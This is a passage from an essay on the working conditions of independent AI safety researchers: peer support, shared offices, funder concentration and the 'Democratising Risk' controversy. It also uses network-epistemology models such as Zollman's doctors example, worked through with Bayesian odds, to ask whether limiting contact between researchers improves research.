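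The gain of four to eight hours, or 10% to 20% of a 40-hour week, also looks large next to the only available estimate of how much work the AI safety field loses to poor mental health. That estimate, 6% to 7%, is a guess that the person who summarised Greenberg's survey got from an AI model. Both figures could be right if the participants were struggling much more than average, but neither is reliable enough to plan around.

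Other suggestions in the same discussion were more modest. One person recommended learning from Jarred Filmer, who has tried starting peer support groups in effective altruism. Another, who had enjoyed playing football with AI safety people in a park, proposed paying for places in Bay Area sports leagues and sending round a sign-up form. This person's only suggestion for people elsewhere was to start a local group.

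The most promising proposal for researchers came from a commenter in another safety-critical industry. When several organisations there faced similar safety problems, the people responsible met on a fixed schedule to compare what they were seeing and work through technical and operational questions, though they had to be careful about commercial secrets. The commenter later realised that these meetings, though not support groups, had made them feel supported because they were no longer trying to make sense of a difficult problem alone.

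A group like this would suit an independent researcher who would never join a therapy programme. Five people studying DNA synthesis screening could meet every fortnight, and each would learn early if somebody else was already working on their question. In biosecurity, they would need to know one another well before sharing dangerous information. The main risk for independent researchers is that organisers will invite only organisations, as the industry groups apparently did, so somebody would have to reserve a few places for people without an employer.

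### The price of being close

Most of the large offices are in places where few people on a short grant can afford to live. CEEALAR puts its costs at about half those of London or San Francisco, and Constellation has to pay for its visiting fellows' housing. Fox and colleagues chose London partly because visas, partners or family kept many talented people there from moving to the Bay Area, but the same reasons keep other people from moving to London.

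Living and working among the same people can also be exhausting. Someone who spent the summer of 2026 on a residency at Constellation was mostly glad of it, because being around people who understood the work made an unusual career less lonely. But they also saw a fair amount of burnout. Residents heard about AI safety over lunch, then went home to housemates who worked on AI. One resident, who had arrived with good connections and plans for a major life change, burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. Some residents felt isolated even though hundreds of people pass through the building.

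The arrangement in Blackpool is more extreme, because residents live where they work. A regular visitor who is friends with the new director acknowledged that this can lead to awkward personal situations, but knew of no serious problem and said the living and working areas were well separated. The stakes are still higher than in an ordinary office, because residents may have to share meals with a colleague they have fallen out with, and would lose their home if they lost their place.

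Many of these places also depend on the same funder. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $3 million in 2023 for Constellation's office, where some of its own staff also worked. Its *Constellation general support* records another $3.2 million. It has also supported LISA, with grants including one of £563,600. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists it among FAR.AI's main funders. If its priorities changed, several offices could lose funding at the same time.

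These organisations also overlap in staff and trustees. Constellation's interim chief executive used to work at Coefficient Giving. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Ryan Kidd of MATS among LISA's trustees. This is natural in a small field, and experienced trustees are presumably good for LISA. But an independent researcher who has made a bad impression on one of these people may have fewer alternatives than the number of offices suggests.

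Sharing a building with funders can make it harder to know why people are being friendly. One user of the Lightcone Offices told Pace that they often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was interested in some research or was trying to work out how to get rewarded, because the questions sounded similar. Habryka thinks that charging for Lighthaven has made relationships there less strange and sycophantic. He may well be right, but charging also means that the researchers with the least money have to ask for a discount.

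## Whether closer contact improves research

People who run mentoring programmes and shared offices generally assume that researchers do better work when they see more of one another. Some independent researchers disagree, at least about their own work. Philosophers and sociologists have built models in which a group learns more reliably when its members share less. The effect appears only under fairly narrow conditions, and even then the models don't support working without any contacts.

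### Reasons to keep a distance

One LessWrong user, who worked on AI safety part-time, considered applying for mentoring through 80,000 Hours but worried that joining the mainstream community would change their incentives. They feared they might start working on whatever topic was popular, or avoid criticising an institution's approach to safety for fear of losing funding. They stayed part-time and chose their own questions, though they missed having company.

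Someone replied that nobody can avoid mainstream influence, since even a solitary researcher must follow new papers and software. They had found working alone much harder, and suggested joining the community but setting aside an hour a month to reconsider one's approach. That is good advice for anyone worried about following research fashions, but it does little for someone afraid of offending a funder.

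Another argument for distance is Wentworth's point that AI safety has no settled methods. A LessWrong commenter made a similar case after someone at FAR.AI said that no other field has junior people working without supervision. The commenter's counterexample was Albert Einstein, who wrote his 1905 papers while working at the Swiss patent office. The commenter conceded that most people who work this way will produce nothing useful, but argued that a few who found new approaches could justify the rest.

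Einstein was less isolated than this suggests. He had no university post when he wrote his first paper on relativity, but he had a salary from the patent office and at least one good critic, his colleague Michele Besso. He discussed his ideas with Besso and thanked him at the end of the paper.

Working alone doesn't guarantee original thinking either. Another independent researcher warned that without colleagues it is especially easy to feel that everything the field does is sensible and obvious. To counter this, they recommended reading critics of one's own area. They also held imaginary meetings with an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider with no attachment to the project, and sometimes had GPT-4 play the parts.

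### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

The best-known example of researchers worrying about offending funders involves two people with university posts, Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, they criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk.

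By their account, the approach combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that it would be valuable for people to become something more than human. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should determine at least some of our decisions. Under the field's original definition of existential risk, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years could count as a catastrophe if technology never advanced much further.

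Cremer and Kemp thought that few people would accept this, and that a field studying threats to everyone shouldn't depend on such unusual values. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, learn more from mainstream risk assessment, and give the public a say in policy recommendations.

In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described how colleagues had reacted to the paper. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and the published text was version 28. Many reviewers disagreed respectfully and improved the paper. Others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. The two authors lost friends, collaborators and mentors in the arguments that followed. Other people thanked them privately but did not want anyone to know they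 agreed.

Cremer said she and Kemp did not know whether the fear of losing funding was justified. Several funders replied that it wasn't. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, apologised for what they had gone through and offered to help fund other detailed criticism. One grantmaker said the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions. Another wrote that whoever had predicted such a reaction did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and the head of EA Funds said it was interested in funding critiques.

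Readers were more critical of the paper itself. Several thought it covered too much. One complained that it often stated a claim with a citation or two but left out the obvious replies, and that it never discussed how a democratic process could represent future generations. This reader thought funders should eventually stop supporting people who consistently argue badly, especially if their arguments could do harm. Others objected that people should answer bad ideas, not suppress them. The reader who raised the funding question admitted that someone who already accepts the dominant view may struggle to tell a bad criticism of it from a good one.

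Only one side has described the pressure, and the reviewers are anonymous. Forum users later disputed whether an outspoken critic of the community had worked on earlier drafts, which might explain some of the hostility. Nobody showed that a funder had punished anyone, but senior people apparently advised against publishing because they thought a funder might, and that alone could keep criticism out of print.

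Independent researchers may be more exposed to this pressure than Cremer and Kemp were, since many depend on short grants from the same few funders. The LessWrong user who turned down mentoring felt free to criticise because they didn't need the community's money. They could probably have had more contact with other researchers and kept that freedom.

### When shared results mislead a group

Kevin Zollman made a case for limiting contact between researchers in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). He used a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to show how honest researchers who share all their results can lead one another to abandon a good idea, even when money and fear play no part.

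Imagine doctors choosing between an old treatment that they know works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse, though they don't know which. In each round, every doctor uses whichever treatment currently looks better, then sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. They learn only from the new treatment's results, so if everyone returns to the old one when the new one is actually better, they will never find out.

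The doctors revise their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to apply to odds. A doctor who gives the new treatment a 0.66 chance of being better has odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or about 1.94. After each result, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if the new treatment is better ÷ chance of this result if it is worse)

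To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

In Zollman's example, four doctors, A, B, C and D, initially put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. A and B therefore use the old treatment, while C and D try the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but C and D both get disappointing results. A disappointing result has a 0.4 chance if the new treatment is better and a 0.6 chance if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds.

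If all four see both results, each multiplies their odds by two-thirds twice. D's odds fall from 1.94 to 0.86, a belief of 0.46. D was the most optimistic of the four, so all of them now prefer the old treatment and they stop testing. The chance that both results would be misleading was 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

The doctors now sit in a ring, in the order A, C, B, D, and each hears only from the two beside them. C and D are not neighbors, so neither hears about the other's disappointing result. D therefore multiplies the odds by two-thirds only once, which leaves them at 1.29, a belief of 0.56.

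| Doctor | Belief before | After, if everyone shares | After, in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

In the ring, D keeps testing, so the better treatment could still be adopted. One more disappointing result, which has a 40% chance, would lower D's belief to 0.46 and end the testing there too. But three encouraging results in a row would raise B's belief to 0.59. B would then start using the new treatment, and C would hear about B's results.

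Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each arrangement, with random starting beliefs. Rings settled on the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but took much longer. He then tested every possible network of three to six people and again found that groups with fewer links were generally more reliable but slower, because having fewer links slowed the spread of both misleading and accurate results. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two.

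He concluded that communities of more isolated researchers are better than well-connected ones when accuracy matters most, but worse when speed does. Many AI safety researchers are in a hurry, so a slightly more reliable answer may be useless to them if it takes longer to reach.

Strong initial opinions, like limited contact, can keep researchers testing a second option. In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman let researchers begin with stronger or weaker opinions about each option's success rate. Suppose two people both expect a treatment to work 75% of the time, one after seeing it succeed in 3 cases out of 4 and the other in 300 out of 400. If it then succeeds in only 4 of the next 10 cases, the first person's estimate falls to 7 out of 14, or 50%, while the second person's falls only to 304 out of 410, or 74%.

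A group of stubborn people can safely share everything, because one bad run won't persuade them all to give up. But when stubborn people were also poorly connected, their groups often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. This is a danger for independent researchers, who may need to be stubborn to work alone.

Philosophers often illustrate the model with stomach ulcers. In 1954 an American doctor, Eddy Palmer, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, using a stain that doesn't show the relevant species well. Research on bacteria as a cause of ulcers then languished until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who later won a Nobel Prize, revived it around 1980. The usual account is that Palmer's study was too widely read, but medical papers from the decade before the study suggest that most researchers had already abandoned the bacterial explanation.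 The story is therefore weak evidence that sharing results held back the research.

### How far the model applies

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of parameter values. It found that fewer links helped only when the problem was hard, which in the model means a small group, little data in each round and two almost equally good options.

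Zollman's simulations used two treatments that were very hard to tell apart. The old one worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each doctor treated 1,000 patients per round. A batch of 1,000 patients given the new treatment would have a success rate below 50% about 46% of the time. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the new treatment's success rate to 51%, the ring's advantage in a group of ten fell below two percentage points, and at 52.5% it disappeared.

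Larger groups also gained little from having fewer links. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. The ring found it 100% of the time but took an average of 1,977 rounds. A gain of less than one percentage point in reliability would rarely justify waiting about a hundred times as long.

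Rosenstock and colleagues also noted that it would be odd to share less data when data are scarce. They preferred that researchers keep testing both options for a while, or require more evidence before dropping one. Either remedy lets researchers use all the available results. They also cited models in which close contact helps, such as when some members try to persuade the others to adopt a fixed view.

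Research on long-term risks may well be one of the hard cases. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) writes that alignment researchers have to work from sparse, indirect evidence because nobody can ethically test a system until it causes a catastrophe. Navaie also checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie judged the papers alone, but if few people check results, misleading ones could easily spread.

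The model still fits this research poorly in one respect, because Zollman's doctors get new results every round. If they keep testing, they will almost certainly reach the truth. A researcher asking whether some method would control an AI system that doesn't exist yet may get no such results for years. If no evidence reveals an error, keeping apart from colleagues can't correct it.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated a different kind of problem, in which people search a huge number of possible solutions. Changing one part of a solution affects how well the other parts work, so a series of small improvements can lead to a dead end. In each round, people copied a more successful neighbour if they had one, and otherwise tried a small change of their own.

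Well-connected groups improved faster at first, but their members soon copied the same fairly good solution and stopped looking for others. Poorly connected groups improved more slowly but eventually did better. Searching for a research agenda is more like this than like Zollman's choice between two treatments. The result also suggests a danger for newcomers, who may all adopt the most successful agenda they can see before anyone has explored the alternatives.

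In both models, a group benefits from having varied ideas for a while and agreeing later. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (2024) argues that many methods of improving group decisions work this way, including sparse networks, people's reluctance to change their minds, and errors in what they pass on. Funders could preserve variety more directly by paying a few people to pursue approaches that most of the field has given up on. Those people could still talk to everyone else.

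### Researchers with no contacts

Zollman recommended limiting information only if the network stayed connected. Everyone in his ring network has two neighbours, and any discovery can eventually reach the whole group. His recommendation therefore doesn't apply to a researcher with no contacts.

Suppose the four doctors had worked alone. A and B started out slightly or strongly sceptical of the new treatment, so they would never have tried it. They would have learned nothing about it from using the old one, so they would never have corrected their mistake. In general, if starting beliefs are random, half of all isolated doctors start out wrongly favouring the old treatment and never learn otherwise. D might have discovered that the new treatment was better, but nobody else would have benefited.

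Independent researchers are rarely cut off to that extent, because most can read other people's work. But many have few readers of their own. Someone who follows every post on LessWrong, and whose own posts get no replies, is exposed to the same misleading results as everyone else. If they pursue a neglected idea and it works, the group may never find out. They therefore face most of the risk of a fully connected group but contribute little of the variety that makes a sparsely connected one useful.

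Work that helps the group may be bad for the person who does it. D keeps testing an option that everyone else has abandoned, and most people who do this will turn out to be wrong. A salaried academic can do it for a few years without losing their income. Someone on a six-month grant needs a funder who will judge them by how well they tested the idea, and they should probably agree on that with the funder before they start.

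### Choosing whom to know

*Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (Burt, 2004) offers evidence about which contacts are worth having. Ronald Burt, a sociologist, argued that people within a group tend to share opinions and information, so someone who knows several groups hears about more alternatives. He illustrated this with two imaginary people, James and Robert, who each have seven contacts. James's contacts all belong to one group and mostly know one another, so he hears much of the same news from each of them. Robert's contacts come from three groups and don't know one another, so he hears about things that people in each group have missed.

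Burt tested the idea on managers at a large American electronics company. Managers whose contacts spanned separate groups were more likely to put forward ideas and to have senior managers rate those ideas as valuable. They also tended to have higher pay and better performance reviews.

These findings don't show that making such contacts gives people good ideas, because curious, able people may be more likely to get to know other groups. Burt himself cautioned that a network can't cause anything, since it is only the setting in which people act. The managers he studied also had salaries and colleagues with reasons to answer their emails, while an independent researcher writing to strangers in other fields has neither.

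Burt's account of what such people do is still useful. A researcher who knows both AI safety people and aviation accident investigators can, at the simplest level, explain to each group what the other finds difficult. She can also carry over a practice that works, such as letting pilots report near misses without punishment. With more experience, she might notice less obvious similarities, for instance that pilots and people monitoring AI agents both learn to ignore alarms that sound too often. She might also combine ideas from both fields into a method that neither has. Few people in AI safety have close links to other fields, so even one such contact could make her unusual.

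But having many different contacts usually means spending less time with each. Aral and Van Alstyne (2011) examine this problem in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*. A contact in a distant field may offer more surprising information, but someone who talks to the researcher every week may pass on more new information overall. Detailed criticism also depends on regular contact, since an accident investigator who gets an email twice a year is unlikely to notice that the researcher's third experiment contradicts her first.

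A researcher with no contacts should probably start with one person who knows the subject and will read drafts regularly. More advisers from that person's office are likely to have read the same papers and to share the same doubts, so she would probably learn more from an hour every few months with someone who has no connection to that office.
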